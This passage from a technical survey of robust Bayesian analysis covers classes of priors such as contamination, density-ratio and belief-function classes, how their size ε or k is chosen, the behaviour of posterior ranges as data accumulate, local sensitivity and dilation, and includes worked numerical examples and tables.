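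Fortini and Ruggeri (1995), in *Concentration function and sensitivity to the prior*, compared posteriors in the same way, using the concentration function of one relative to another to bound the posterior probabilities of all events at once. An ordinary posterior range concerns one quantity at a time. Updating does not generally preserve the class, as Arias-Nicolás and colleagues note, so an analyst cannot carry g forward from one observation to the next, although this is possible with the two bounds of a density-ratio class.

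### Belief functions

Wasserman (1990), in *Prior Envelopes Based on Belief Functions*, generated classes of priors from a theory that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s. The analyst divides probability among sets of values of θ rather than among single values, and the weight on a set may lie anywhere inside it. The lower probability of an event, called its belief, is the total weight of the sets that lie inside the event. The upper probability is the total weight of the sets that overlap it. The class contains every prior that gives each event a probability between these limits.

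Quantile classes, Huber's class and distribution bands can all be described by assigning weights to sets of parameter values. A quantile class assigns weight to its cells. Huber's class spreads a weight of 1 − ε over single points according to π0 and assigns the remaining ε to the set of all values. A distribution band assigns weight to the intervals between corresponding percentiles of F_U and F_L, because each percentile of the prior can lie anywhere in its interval. Total variation neighborhoods cannot always be described this way.

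Wasserman showed that posterior bounds for these classes can be calculated from upper and lower expectations, without a search over priors. The upper posterior probability of A is U/(U + V). U is the weighted average of the highest likelihood in the part of each set that lies inside A, with zero for sets that don't meet A. V is the weighted average of the lowest likelihood in each set, with zero for sets that meet A. In the success-rate example after one failure, let A be θ = 0.8. The cell {0.1} has weight 0.8, lies outside A and has likelihood 0.9, so it contributes 0.72 to V. The cell {0.8, 0.9} has weight 0.2 and meets A at θ = 0.8, where the likelihood is 0.2, so it contributes 0.04 to U and nothing to V. The upper probability is 0.04/0.76, or 0.053.

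### Which class contains which

Several of these classes nest when they share a base prior and a tolerance ε. The quantile-matching contamination class lies inside Huber's class by definition. Huber's class lies inside the total variation neighborhood, because contamination with weight ε cannot change any event's probability by more than ε. The total variation neighborhood lies inside the Kolmogorov neighborhood, which applies the same limit to fewer events, and the Lévy neighborhood contains all of them.

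The table shows the effect in the success-rate example, with ε = 0.1. Under the base prior, the success rates θ = 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their probabilities under another prior are p1, p2 and p3. The last two columns refer to θ = 0.8, which has a posterior probability of 0.027 under the base prior after one failure.

| Class | Constraint | Prior range | Posterior range |
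|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination matching the cells | p1 = 0.8; p2 and p3 at least 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.024 to 0.029 |
| Quantile class | p1 = 0.8 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.053 |
| Arbitrary contamination | p1 at least 0.72; p2 and p3 at least 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.024 to 0.055 |
| Total variation | Each within 0.1 of its base value | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.059 |
| Kolmogorov | p1 within 0.1 of 0.8; p1 + p2 within 0.1 of 0.9 | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.087 |

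Under the Kolmogorov constraint, a weight of 0.1 can move to θ = 0.8 from each of its neighbours, which triples its prior probability although the distribution function never changes by more than 0.1. A band therefore allows the probability of an interval to change by twice as much as the probability of a tail. Only arbitrary contamination and its restricted version keep the lower posterior probability above zero, because under them each value keeps a share of its base probability.

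Quantile classes have no fixed place in this order. Here the quantile class fits inside the total variation neighborhood, but only because the cell with two values has a small probability. In the normal example, a quantile class can include a prior that puts all its weight on three points, which is at the maximum total variation distance from the base prior. Density-ratio classes do not fit into this order either. With k = 2, the density-ratio class includes the prior (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), which Huber's class excludes because p1 is too low. Huber's class includes (0.72, 0.19, 0.09), which the density-ratio class excludes because p2 is more than twice p3.

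### One method for many constraints

Most of these constraints are linear in the prior. Fixing a cell's probability, bounding a quantile and bounding a prior mean all fix or bound the prior average of some function of θ, called a generalised moment. *Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models* (Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi, 2006) describes a general method for classes with m constraints of the form ∫ k_i(θ) π(dθ) ≤ a_i. Bounds on quantiles are the most common case, with k_i equal to 1 inside a cell and 0 outside it.

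The posterior expectation is a ratio, so the method first divides the prior by its marginal likelihood. The result is a measure that no longer has total weight one but gives the likelihood an integral of exactly one. The denominator disappears, and the constraints stay linear once k_i − a_i replaces k_i. Linear programming theory then turns the search over measures into a search over a few numbers. The upper posterior expectation is the smallest λ for which non-negative multipliers b_1, …, b_m satisfy

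λ f(x|θ) + Σ b_i (k_i(θ) − a_i) ≥ φ(θ) f(x|θ) for every θ.

Such a λ is an upper bound because, when both sides are averaged over any prior in the class, the sum becomes zero or negative, so λ times the marginal likelihood is at least as large as the numerator of the posterior expectation. If the inequality holds at every θ, the bound is valid even when the analyst stops before finding the smallest λ. Under technical conditions on the functions, Betrò and colleagues prove that the smallest λ equals the upper end of the range, and that a prior concentrated on at most m + 1 points reaches it.

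In the success-rate example, the quantile class has one equality constraint, p1 = 0.8, whose multiplier b can have either sign. For the event θ = 0.8, the three conditions are

- 0.9λ + 0.2b ≥ 0 at θ = 0.1,
- 0.2λ − 0.8b ≥ 0.2 at θ = 0.8,
- 0.1λ − 0.8b ≥ 0 at θ = 0.9.

The smallest solution is λ = 1/19, or about 0.053, with b = −0.24. The first two conditions hold with equality, and the extreme prior puts its weight on exactly those two values.

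The method can also handle shape constraints. Writing a symmetric unimodal prior as a mixture of uniform distributions, as in the previous section, turns a bound on one of its quantiles into a linear constraint on the mixture weights. A distribution band imposes a constraint at every θ, which is too many for the finite form. Imposing the band at only a few points gives a larger class of priors, so the resulting range contains the true range but may be wider.

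When θ takes finitely many values, every class in the table leads to an ordinary linear program. Cozman uses the same rescaling for Bayesian networks in which the expert has given linear constraints on several local distributions. The program needs a variable for every combination of values of the uncertain nodes, so ten nodes with four values each need about a million variables. When θ is continuous, the difficulty is checking the inequality at every value. Betrò and colleagues extend the theory to priors on θ when θ is itself a probability distribution. Algorithms for the resulting program exist in principle, but an analyst must first replace the infinite-dimensional space of distributions with a finite approximation. Betrò and colleagues leave that problem open.

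## How the size of a class was chosen and defended

Each class in the previous sections has at least one number that sets its size, such as ε for contamination, k for density ratios or δ for a Kolmogorov band. Whether a conclusion looks robust often depends on that number, so an analyst needs a reason for choosing it.

### Turning an expert's doubt into a number

One defence of ε is that it represents the error made in eliciting the prior. Berger and Berliner introduced it that way, Sivaganesan calls it the amount of elicitation "error", and Pericchi calls it the assessed amount of error in the base prior. Neither Sivaganesan nor Pericchi explains how to assess it. An obvious method is to ask the expert how far a stated probability could be wrong.

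Let P0(A) be the base probability of an event A. Over Huber's class, the prior probability of A runs from (1 − ε)P0(A) to (1 − ε)P0(A) + ε, so it can fall by up to ε·P0(A) and rise by up to ε(1 − P0(A)). Suppose an expert gives m as the median of θ but thinks the probability of a value below m could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The base probability is 0.5, so the class allows a shift of ε/2 in each direction, and a shift of 0.05 requires ε = 0.1.

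Asking about a different event can give a very different ε. Suppose the same expert names a value that θ is below with probability 0.9, and is again unsure by 0.05 either way. Lowering the probability to 0.85 requires an ε of about 0.06, but raising it to 0.95 requires an ε of 0.5, because contamination can raise the probability of this event by at most 0.1ε. With ε = 0.5, however, the probability of a value below m can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which contradicts what the expert said about the median, so no single ε expresses both statements accurately.

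### Absolute and relative error

The mismatch is much worse for rare events. With ε = 0.1, an event with a base probability of 0.001 can have a probability as high as 0.1009 (see the section on Huber's class). But an expert who is unsure whether one event's probability is 0.45 or 0.55 may still be very confident that some remote outcome has a probability well below 0.1.

In a factor-k class, the median statement requires k = 1.22, since the odds at a probability of 0.55 are 1.22 to 1. For small k, the rare event's upper probability is roughly 0.001k, so with this k it is only 0.0012.

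Some methods measure the distance between two priors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. *Selection of KL neighbourhood in robust Bayesian inference* (2016) discusses one such method, in which errors in the likelihood and the prior together appear as an error in the posterior. A Kullback–Leibler neighborhood of the base prior falls between the other two types. The table shows what each type implies when its size is chosen to fit the uncertain median, and what happens when an analyst instead chooses ε or k to let the rare event be about ten times as probable as the expert said.

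| Class | Event with base probability 0.5 | Event with base probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0009 to 0.1009 |
| k = 1.22 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence up to 0.005 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.0056 |
| ε = 0.009 | 0.496 to 0.505 | 0.00099 to 0.0100 |
| k = 10 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.0001 to 0.0099 |

The difference arises because ε measures absolute error and k measures relative error. An expert who is unsure by 0.05 about a median and by a factor of ten about a rare event can't use either number alone. An ε small enough for the rare event implies that the median is accurate to within half a percentage point, while a k large enough for the rare event barely constrains the median.

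Under arbitrary contamination, for any event that contains at least one possible value of θ, some prior in the class gives a probability of at least ε, however small the event's base probability. The event's upper prior probability is therefore at least ε. To show that its prior probability is below one in a million, an analyst would need an ε below one in a million, and so would have to claim near-perfect accuracy everywhere else. With ε = 0.1, an analyst cannot show that any such event's prior probability is below a strict limit, such as one on acceptable risk of harm.

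Each event's upper probability is at least ε, but disjoint events share the same total contaminating mass of ε. With ε = 0.1, if twenty disjoint events each have a base probability of 0.001, each has an upper probability of 0.1009. The upper probability that one of the twenty occurs is 0.118, far less than the sum of their separate upper probabilities, 2.018.

Restricting the contamination lowers the upper probability of some events. In the normal example, where the base prior has mean 0 and variance 2, values of θ above 4.37 have a base probability of 0.001. Requiring only that the contamination be unimodal leaves their upper probability at 0.101, because a flat density that extends far to the right can put nearly all of its weight above 4.37. Requiring symmetry lowers it to 0.051, because half of the contamination must then lie below 0. Requiring the contamination to match the base prior's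 quartiles lowers it to 0.026, which is still a large error for a probability of 0.001.

### Covering the plausible priors

Lavine's standard is that a class should contain almost all of the plausible priors and almost none of the implausible ones. The analyst can apply it without interpreting ε as an error, by writing down a few priors that seem as reasonable as the base prior and checking how large the class must be to include them.

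In the normal example, the base prior has quartiles at −0.954 and 0.954. A Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, can have the same median and quartiles. An expert who has stated only the median and quartiles has given no reason to prefer one distribution over the other. How large a neighborhood must be to include the Cauchy prior depends heavily on the type of neighborhood.

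| Neighborhood of the normal prior | Smallest size that includes the Cauchy prior |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | δ = 0.08 |
| Total variation | ε = 0.19 |
| Arbitrary contamination | ε = 0.42 |
| Density ratio with U = kL | No finite k is large enough |

Huber's class needs such a large ε to include the Cauchy prior because every member's density must be at least 1 − ε times the base density everywhere, and the Cauchy density falls to 58% of the normal density near θ = 1.76. A density-ratio class with U = kL cannot include the Cauchy prior for any k, because the ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density grows without limit in the tails.

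At x = 1, the ordinary 95% credible interval has a posterior probability of 0.96 under the Cauchy prior, almost the same as under the normal prior. But when the class is enlarged to ε = 0.42 to include the Cauchy prior, arbitrary contamination lowers the bound on that probability to 0.57. Besides this plausible prior, the class then contains many implausible ones, and one of those sets the bound. The two parts of Lavine's standard conflict whenever a class has only one number to adjust, so meeting both usually requires changing the form of the class as well as its size.

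A parametric class fails in the opposite way. It contains only members of one family, such as all normal priors with mean 0 and variance between 1 and 4. Pericchi notes that such classes are simple to compute and explain, and may involve assessments more familiar to the expert, but may not allow enough variation. At x = 5, the ordinary 95% interval has a posterior probability between 0.85 and 0.95 under every prior in this class, but 0.63 under the Cauchy prior. Widening the variance limits would not give any member the Cauchy's heavy tails.

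### Four criteria that pull in different directions

In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994), Berger proposed more general criteria. As Pericchi lists them, a class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior, and extensible to problems with many parameters. Only the third criterion directly concerns size, and it sets a minimum but no maximum.

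No class meets all four equally well. Quantile classes are easy to elicit, but Pericchi objects that they allow very wild priors. He considers them unsuitable for many parameters without shape constraints, and these constraints make computation harder. Density-ratio classes are easy to compute with but hard to elicit. Bose, who worked with mixture classes, found that the main difficulty was turning the available prior information into a suitable class, and suggested ranges of tail thickness as one kind of information to use.

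The fourth criterion affects the size of a class more than it first appears to. If a model has ten independent parameters and an analyst allows ε = 0.1 in the prior for each, the joint prior has to keep only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the joint base density. A single Huber class on all ten parameters would need ε = 0.65 to include every such combination. If the analyst instead allows a factor of 2 for each parameter, the joint density-ratio class would need k = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An analyst who sets ε = 0.1 for the joint prior of ten parameters is claiming much more accuracy than one who sets ε = 0.1 for a single parameter, because each separate ε would have to be about 0.01 to keep the joint ε at 0.1.

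In a few problems, the class of all distributions gives useful bounds, so nobody has to defend its size. Pericchi's example is a 1987 result by James Berger and Thomas Sellke about testing whether an effect is exactly zero. Suppose an observation with standard deviation 1 equals 1.96, giving a conventional p-value of 0.05. The hypothesis θ = 0 has prior probability one half, and the other half can have any distribution. The posterior probability of θ = 0 is smallest when that distribution puts all its weight on θ = 1.96, and even then it is 0.13, so no choice of distribution can bring it down to 0.05. Pericchi calls such conclusions compelling and uncontroversial but says there are few of them. More often, the class of all distributions gives posterior bounds of 0 and 1.

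### Convention, and reporting several sizes

Published examples often use a round number for ε. Sivaganesan uses ε = 0.1 for the normal observation and the intelligence test, without giving a reason. Moreno and colleagues use 0.2 in their main example. Using the same ε makes methods easier to compare, since a reader can see that one class gives a narrower range than another. The comparison is only fair if ε means the same thing in both classes, and a conventional value is not evidence about any particular expert.

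When an analyst can't settle on satisfactory bounds L and U, Lavine suggests studying how the posterior range varies with the bounds instead of fixing one size in advance. If the range stays narrow for all reasonable bounds, the analyst can be confident in the prediction. If it becomes wide for some of them, the prediction depends heavily on the prior.

The table applies this to the lower probability of the ordinary 95% interval under arbitrary contamination.

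| ε | Lower probability at x = 1 | Lower probability at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

An analyst who has to make a decision can also work backwards to find the ε at which the decision could change. In the earlier example, the analyst would act in the same way whenever the interval's probability exceeded 0.8. From the formula in the section on Huber's class, the lower bound on that probability falls to 0.8 when ε/(1 − ε) equals (0.95/0.8 − 1)/r, where r is the highest likelihood outside the interval divided by the marginal likelihood m0. This gives ε = 0.17 at x = 1 and ε = 0.028 at x = 3.

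To use these break-even values, the analyst must judge whether the error could exceed a given amount, which is easier than saying exactly how large it is. The median question can be used here too. At x = 3, the conclusion is safe only if the stated probability of a value below the median is accurate to within 0.014, which few experts would claim. At x = 1, the figure is 0.085, which an expert might reasonably accept. Agreement on the median would not be enough by itself, because ε must also cover the errors in all the other stated probabilities.

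### Allowing more error in the tails

An expert who is surer of some parts of the prior than of others can use the varying error ε(θ) from the previous section, but not when the contamination q is arbitrary. Suppose that ε(θ) is 0.1 over one half of the base prior and 0.4 over the other half, so the retained part of the base prior has a total weight of 0.75. The contamination adds 0.1 if q lies entirely in the first half and 0.4 if it lies entirely in the second, so the total is 0.85 or 1.15 instead of the 1 required of a probability distribution. Moreno and colleagues prove that ε has to be constant when contaminations are arbitrary.

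The function works when q has to match stated cell probabilities and ε is constant within each cell. If cell i has probability αᵢ and error εᵢ, an event A inside the cell has an upper prior probability of

(1 − εᵢ)P0(A) + εᵢαᵢ.

The floor under this upper probability is now εᵢαᵢ instead of ε. If the outermost cells are the outer quarters of the prior and have the error of 0.4 that Moreno and colleagues suggest for the tails, the floor there is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, the same as under arbitrary contamination with ε = 0.1. To lower it, the expert has to define a smaller outer cell. In the normal example, the top 1% of the base prior begins at 3.29. With that cell and the same error, values above 4.37 have an upper prior probability of 0.0046, less than five times their base probability.

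Smaller cells therefore make ε behave more like a relative error, but the expert must then know that the top cell has a probability of exactly 0.01. The class lets the shape of the tail vary but fixes its total weight, so if 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten, no prior in the class has the correct weight. Moreno and colleagues also prove a version for two parameters, in which the expert trusts the distribution of the first parameter and the cell probabilities of the second given the first.

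Another option is to use more than one kind of contamination. *Bayesian robustness with more than one class of contaminations*, a 1994 article by Bose, combines local and non-local contaminations for what it terms "prior information of graded precision". As a simple illustration, suppose that a prior consists of

- the base prior, with weight 0.90,
- a local contamination, with weight 0.09, whose density is at most twice the base density,
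- an arbitrary contamination, with weight 0.01.

An event with a base probability of 0.5 can then have any prior probability from 0.45 to 0.55, while one with a base probability of 0.001 can have a prior probability no higher than 0.011. These limits fit an expert who is unsure by 0.05 about the median and by a factor of about ten about the rare event. Neither ε nor k alone could fit both judgments. But the expert then has to justify two weights and a limit on the density instead of one number.

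### Asking the question that matters most

Berger's overview treats interactive elicitation as a separate topic. The analyst starts with a rough class, computes the posterior range, and goes back to the expert only if the range is too wide. The initial size of the class then matters less, because the analyst can shrink the class wherever doing so would affect the answer.

Moreno and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The calculation from the previous section, which contaminates one cell at a time, identifies the most influential cell. The analyst then looks for the point where splitting that cell would narrow the full range most, and asks the expert for the probability of each part.

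In their example with three cells bounded by the quartiles, the median was the best new boundary for all four observations they tried. At x = 0, adding it reduces the width of the range for the probability that θ ≤ 0 from 0.22 (Moreno and colleagues give 0.21) to 0.087. At x = 1, after the question about the median, the cell between −0.954 and 0 is the most influential and alone produces a width of 0.037, so the next question should concern that cell. Derivatives that measure the effect of a very small contamination ranked the cells in the same order with less computation.

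These predictions assume that the expert's answer will agree with the base prior. If the expert is unsure about the shape of the base prior within the chosen cell, Moreno and colleagues recommend replacing that part of the prior with a new curve that fits the answer. The range after the question can then differ from the one the analyst predicted.

A more basic objection is that the data now influence the prior, because the analyst chooses each question after seeing x. Moreno and colleagues accept that some dependence is inherent in the method. The dependence is limited, however, if the expert answers without seeing the data, because each answer is then still a prior judgment. Stopping once the range is narrow enough does no harm if the answers are correct, because the expert's actual opinion remains in the class at every stage. The greater danger is that an expert who has answered many questions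 will give exact probabilities just to finish, which would make the class smaller without real knowledge to justify it.

### Paying for robustness with precision

An analyst can narrow the posterior range by changing the class or by making a less precise claim. The title of De la Horra and Fernández's 1993 article on ε-contaminated priors describes a trade-off between robustness and precision. Al-Labadi and Evans, whose work on the most robust intervals appeared in an earlier section, generalise a later result by De la Horra and Fernández.

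The normal example at x = 3, shown in the table for ε = 0.1, illustrates the trade-off. The ordinary 95% interval has a low bound mainly because its upper end, 3.60, is close to the best-supported value of θ. Moving only that end further out leaves the contamination with less well-supported values.

| Interval | Length | Posterior probability under the base prior | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|
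| 0.40 to 3.60 | 3.20 | 0.950 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 to 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.968 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 to 4.66 | 4.26 | 0.974 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 to 5.00 | 4.60 | 0.975 | 0.87 |

An interval for θ that is safe at the 0.8 level must therefore be a third longer than the ordinary one. The extra length hardly changes the probability under the base prior and only protects against the contamination.

With ε = 0.05, an upper end of 4.14 would be enough to reach 0.8, and the interval would be 3.74 long instead of 4.26. An analyst who doubles ε to be cautious therefore makes the reported interval about half a unit longer, and can ask whether the added protection justifies the lost precision. Weighing the two is a better basis for choosing ε than picking a round number, although it doesn't show how much caution the expert's prior deserves.

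### Walley's objection to starting from one prior

All of these methods adjust the neighborhood around a base prior, but Peter Walley objected to the base prior itself. In his view, building a neighborhood around a precise prior assumes the precision that is in question. Calling ε the error in π0 suggests that π0 differs from a correct prior, but there is no correct prior if the expert has no exact probabilities. The method also requires an expert who cannot state one exact probability to accept a complete curve, which specifies infinitely many, before expressing any doubt.

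The Cauchy example shows why this objection matters in practice. Given the same median and quartiles from an expert, one analyst may fit a normal prior and another a Cauchy prior. The Huber class built around the normal prior includes the Cauchy prior only if ε is at least 0.42. The class built around the Cauchy prior includes the normal prior only if ε = 1, because the ratio of the normal density to the Cauchy density approaches zero in the tails. The two classes can therefore give different posterior ranges even though the expert told both analysts the same thing.

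Robust Bayesians replied that they assume less than this. According to a review of Berger and Berliner's paper, the robust Bayesian assumes only that subjective information can be quantified as a class of possible distributions. *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, likewise holds that elicitation can realistically produce only a class of all plausible priors. On this view, the class represents the expert's opinion, and π0 is just a convenient way to describe it.

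The reply is right about the meaning of π0, since a posterior range can be calculated without π0 being anyone's actual opinion. But it does not explain why an opinion that consists only of a few rough probabilities should be represented by a neighborhood around a smooth curve. An analyst who takes the reply seriously has to check the whole class with the expert, including what it implies about rare events, and not just π0 and ε.

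An analyst can build a class without a base prior. Pericchi defines quantile classes by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each chosen set, so the expert's doubt about the median becomes a single condition, that the probability of a value below m lies between 0.45 and 0.55. This condition requires no ε, but it does not restrict the prior in any other way, so a remote event entirely above m can have any prior probability from 0 to 0.55. Under Huber's class with ε = 0.1, the upper limit was 0.1009 because the base prior included information about the tail that the expert may not have had. Without a base prior, the expert has to supply a limit for every rare event that matters.

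The near-ignorance classes that Walley developed with Pericchi avoid a base prior in a different way, by allowing every possible centre. They still have a size, which in the double-exponential class from the first section depends on the spread τ. Raising τ from 2 to 14 narrows the range of the posterior mean from ±0.71 to ±0.1. Pericchi acknowledges that these classes still require some elicitation.

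## What happens to posterior ranges as data arrive

Most of the ranges so far came from a single observation. As data accumulate, the likelihood concentrates on fewer values of θ and the prior usually matters less. Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, notes that for most classes in the literature, posterior ranges shrink to zero as the sample grows. This holds for a fixed quantity, such as the posterior mean, but can fail for the probability of a credible interval because the interval also shrinks.

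### Fixed events and shrinking intervals

Suppose the normal example has n observations instead of one, and their average is 0. The base prior is still normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and the class is Huber's arbitrary contamination class with ε = 0.1.

| n | 95% credible interval | Posterior range for that interval | Posterior range for −0.5 < θ < 0.5 | Range of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
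| 1 | ±1.60 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.39 to 0.55 | ±0.10 |
| 10 | ±0.60 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.78 to 0.93 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.77 to 0.98 | above 0.9999 | ±0.05 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | 0.29 to 1.00 | above 0.9999 | ±0.014 |

The lower bound from the section on Huber's class is P0(C|x)/(1 + ε*r), where ε* is 1/9 here and r is the highest likelihood outside the interval divided by m0. Comparing m0 with the highest likelihood at any θ shows how r grows. Given θ, the sample mean has variance 1/n, so its density has a maximum of √(n/(2π)). Averaged over the base prior, the sample mean has variance 2 + 1/n, so m0, its density at 0, is 1/√(2π(2 + 1/n)). The maximum is therefore √(2n + 1) times m0.

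The ends of a 95% interval always lie about two standard errors from its centre, so the likelihood there is a nearly constant fraction of its peak value, 0.28 at n = 1 and about 0.15 in large samples. Multiplying the two factors gives r = 0.48, 2.1 and 20.7 for n = 1, 100 and 10,000, with lower bounds of 0.90, 0.77 and 0.29 respectively.

At n = 10,000, about 1% of the base prior lies inside the interval. The worst contamination puts 10% of the prior at a single point just outside it. That point fits the data less well than the centre, but it receives 70% of the posterior probability.

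For the fixed event, the likelihood outside the event falls like e^(−n/8), which easily outweighs the growth of √(2n + 1). This requires that the true value not lie on the event's boundary. When the sample mean is 0, the range for the probability that θ ≤ 0 widens from [0.19, 0.81] at n = 100 to [0.03, 0.97] at n = 10,000.

The analyst can still learn a good deal from the data when the lower bound is only 0.29. At n = 10,000, θ is practically certain to be within 0.05 of 0 under every prior in the class, and the priors disagree only about whether it is within 0.02. To get an interval with a lower probability of 0.95, the analyst can widen the ordinary interval by a factor of 1.4 at n = 100 and 1.7 at n = 10,000. The necessary factor grows very slowly with n.

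The problem arises because θ is continuous. If θ takes finitely many values, m0 is at least the peak likelihood times the base probability of the value where the peak occurs. The ratio of the peak to m0 therefore cannot exceed one divided by that base probability. In the success-rate example, the ratio stays below 1.25 however many failures occur.

### Conflict and sample size

Al-Labadi and Evans connect the same ratio to prior-data conflict. They check for conflict by computing the probability, under the base prior, of data at least as improbable as the data observed. In their normal example, described in the section on Huber's class, this probability was 0.81 for the sample that agreed with the prior and 0.0005 for the one that did not. The ratio was far larger for the second sample.

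Their other example has 20 trials with an unknown success probability. The base prior has mean 0.2 and carries about as much information as 25 earlier trials. With 3 successes, the check gives 0.71 and the ratio is 1.42. With 17 successes, the check gives about 6 in a million and the ratio is 46,396. The sample size is the same in both cases, so the difference in the ratio comes from the conflict between the base prior and the data.

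Al-Labadi and Evans conclude that their inferences are robust when the base prior passes the check. That is reasonable for their samples of 20, but the ratio grows with n, and the check does not detect this. In the table above, the sample mean equals the prior mean, so the check gives its highest value, 1, at every n, while the ratio rises from 1.7 to 141. The lower probability of a 95% interval can be 0.29 even when the prior passes the check with this value.

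One of their recommended inferences avoids the problem. They measure the evidence for a value of θ by dividing its posterior density by its prior density, and estimate θ by the value with the highest ratio. This is also the value with the highest likelihood, so the estimate does not depend on the prior for θ. The prior still affects the probability the analyst assigns to an interval around the estimate.

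### The derivative at ε = 0

A local sensitivity analysis tries to avoid choosing ε. The analyst computes how fast a posterior quantity starts to change when a little contamination enters the prior, which is the derivative of the quantity with respect to ε at ε = 0. If ρ0 is the posterior mean under the base prior, the derivative in the direction of a contamination q is

∫ (θ − ρ0) f(x|θ) q(dθ) / m0.

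The local sensitivity is the largest value of this derivative over the permitted contaminations. Under arbitrary contamination, the q that gives this value is again a point mass.

For the single observation x = 1, the local sensitivity is 1.69. Multiplying it by ε = 0.1 gives an estimate that the posterior mean can rise by 0.17, close to the exact figure of 0.16. At x = 3, the local sensitivity is 10.4, so the estimated rise is 1.04, but the exact figure is 0.69. The linear approximation is therefore less accurate when the observation conflicts with the prior, which is when the analyst most needs it.

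Kadane and Srinivasan extend the idea to decisions. They propose the largest derivative of the optimal decision over the class as an index of robustness. Under squared-error loss, the optimal decision is the posterior mean, and the index is based on the derivative above. They also show how to find the range of optimal decisions over a class by solving a series of linear problems in place of the search.

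A derivative has no natural scale, so an analyst still has to decide whether 1.69 is large. In a discussion printed with Sivaganesan's paper, Fabrizio Ruggeri considered two proposed ways to decide and found neither satisfactory. The obvious method is to multiply the derivative by a plausible amount of contamination, but this again requires choosing ε.

Sivaganesan reports that Paul Gustafson found classes for which the local sensitivity does not fall to zero as n grows, and others with several parameters for which it increases without limit. In the normal example with a sample mean of 0, local sensitivity falls only from 1.05 at n = 1 to 0.86 in very large samples. In 1995, Gustafson and Larry Wasserman showed that several measures of the change in the whole posterior grow like n^(k/2), where k is the number of parameters. The ratio √(2n + 1) is an example with k = 1. With ten parameters,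 quadrupling the data makes such a measure about a thousand times larger.

In large samples, the derivative overstates how far contamination can move the posterior mean, so it is not evidence that the mean becomes more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate. At n = 10,000, the derivative predicts that contamination with ε = 0.1 can move the mean by 0.086, but the largest shift in the table is 0.014. The approximation is accurate only when ε√(2n + 1) is much smaller than 1, so at this sample size ε must be far below 0.007. For the probability of the credible interval, however, the derivative grows and the range does widen.

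### What constraints on the contamination change

Sivaganesan showed that reasonable constraints on the contaminations restore the expected behaviour. If their densities share an upper bound, the local sensitivity of the posterior mean falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If the slopes of those densities also share a bound, it falls at least as fast as 1/n.

The two rates differ because they depend on how sharply the contamination can change where the likelihood is concentrated, a region whose width is proportional to 1/√n. A contamination with limited height can still jump from a low density to a high one in the middle of this region, which shifts the posterior mean by a fixed fraction of the region's width. A contamination with limited slopes is nearly flat across such a narrow region, so it can hardly shift the mean.

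The posterior range of the mean shrinks at the same rates, while the length of a credible interval shrinks like 1/√n. Under a limit on height alone, the range can therefore remain a fixed share of the interval's length, however large the sample. A limit on slopes makes the range negligible relative to the interval as n grows.

Unimodal contaminations can be arbitrarily tall at the mode, but Sivaganesan still obtains the 1/n rate for them when the true value is not at the mode. A unimodal density can be at most 1 at distance 1 from its mode, so it cannot form a spike there. In the normal example with a sample mean of 1 and n = 10,000, requiring the contamination to be unimodal with its mode at 0 reduces the local sensitivity from 1.1 to 0.0002 and raises the lower probability of the 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.94.

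Excluding point masses is not enough by itself to make the local sensitivity fall to zero, and Ruggeri suggested looking for the largest class of priors in which it does. When the sample is large, shape constraints on the prior therefore determine whether the probability of a credible interval remains informative.

### When any observation widens the range

Even a single observation can cause dilation, in which the posterior range widens at both ends. Factor-k classes avoid this. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman investigated when dilation happens.

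Two coins each land heads with probability 0.5, but nobody knows whether the tosses are related. The probability p that both land heads can then be anything from 0, if they always differ, to 0.5, if they always match. Before either toss, the second coin has probability 0.5 of heads under every distribution in the class. This probability becomes 2p if the first coin lands heads and 1 − 2p if it lands tails, so either result widens the range from the single value 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

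Contamination neighborhoods produce a milder form of dilation, in which a probability range widens whatever the observation. For example, suppose the base distribution describes two independent fair coin tosses, and their joint distribution is contaminated with ε = 0.1. The probability that the second coin lands heads ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 before the first toss and from 0.41 to 0.59 after it, whatever the result.

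For a convex class, dilation can occur only if the event and the observation are independent under at least one distribution in the class. Otherwise, one outcome of the observation would raise the event's probability under every distribution, so the lower probability could not fall after that outcome.

Huber's class has a sharper condition. Let A be the event, let the observation be B or not B, and write d for P0(A and B) − P0(A)P0(B), which is zero under independence. Applying Huber's bounds to each outcome shows that the observation dilates A exactly when

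- d is less than ε times both P0(A)P0(not B) and P0(not A)P0(B), and
- −d is less than ε times both P0(A)P0(B) and P0(not A)P0(not B).

If A and B are independent under the base distribution and neither is certain or impossible, any positive ε causes dilation. For the two fair coins with ε = 0.1, dilation occurs when the base probability of a second head after a first head lies between 0.45 and 0.55. A more informative observation does not dilate the event, because it shifts the range rather than only widening it.

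Dilation can also occur when the likelihood is known exactly and only the prior varies. Suppose a component came from one of two factories and from either a good or a bad batch, and the base prior gives each of the four combinations probability 0.25. A component from a good batch passes a test with probability 0.9, and one from a bad batch passes with probability 0.1. Under the base prior, the test result is independent of the factory.

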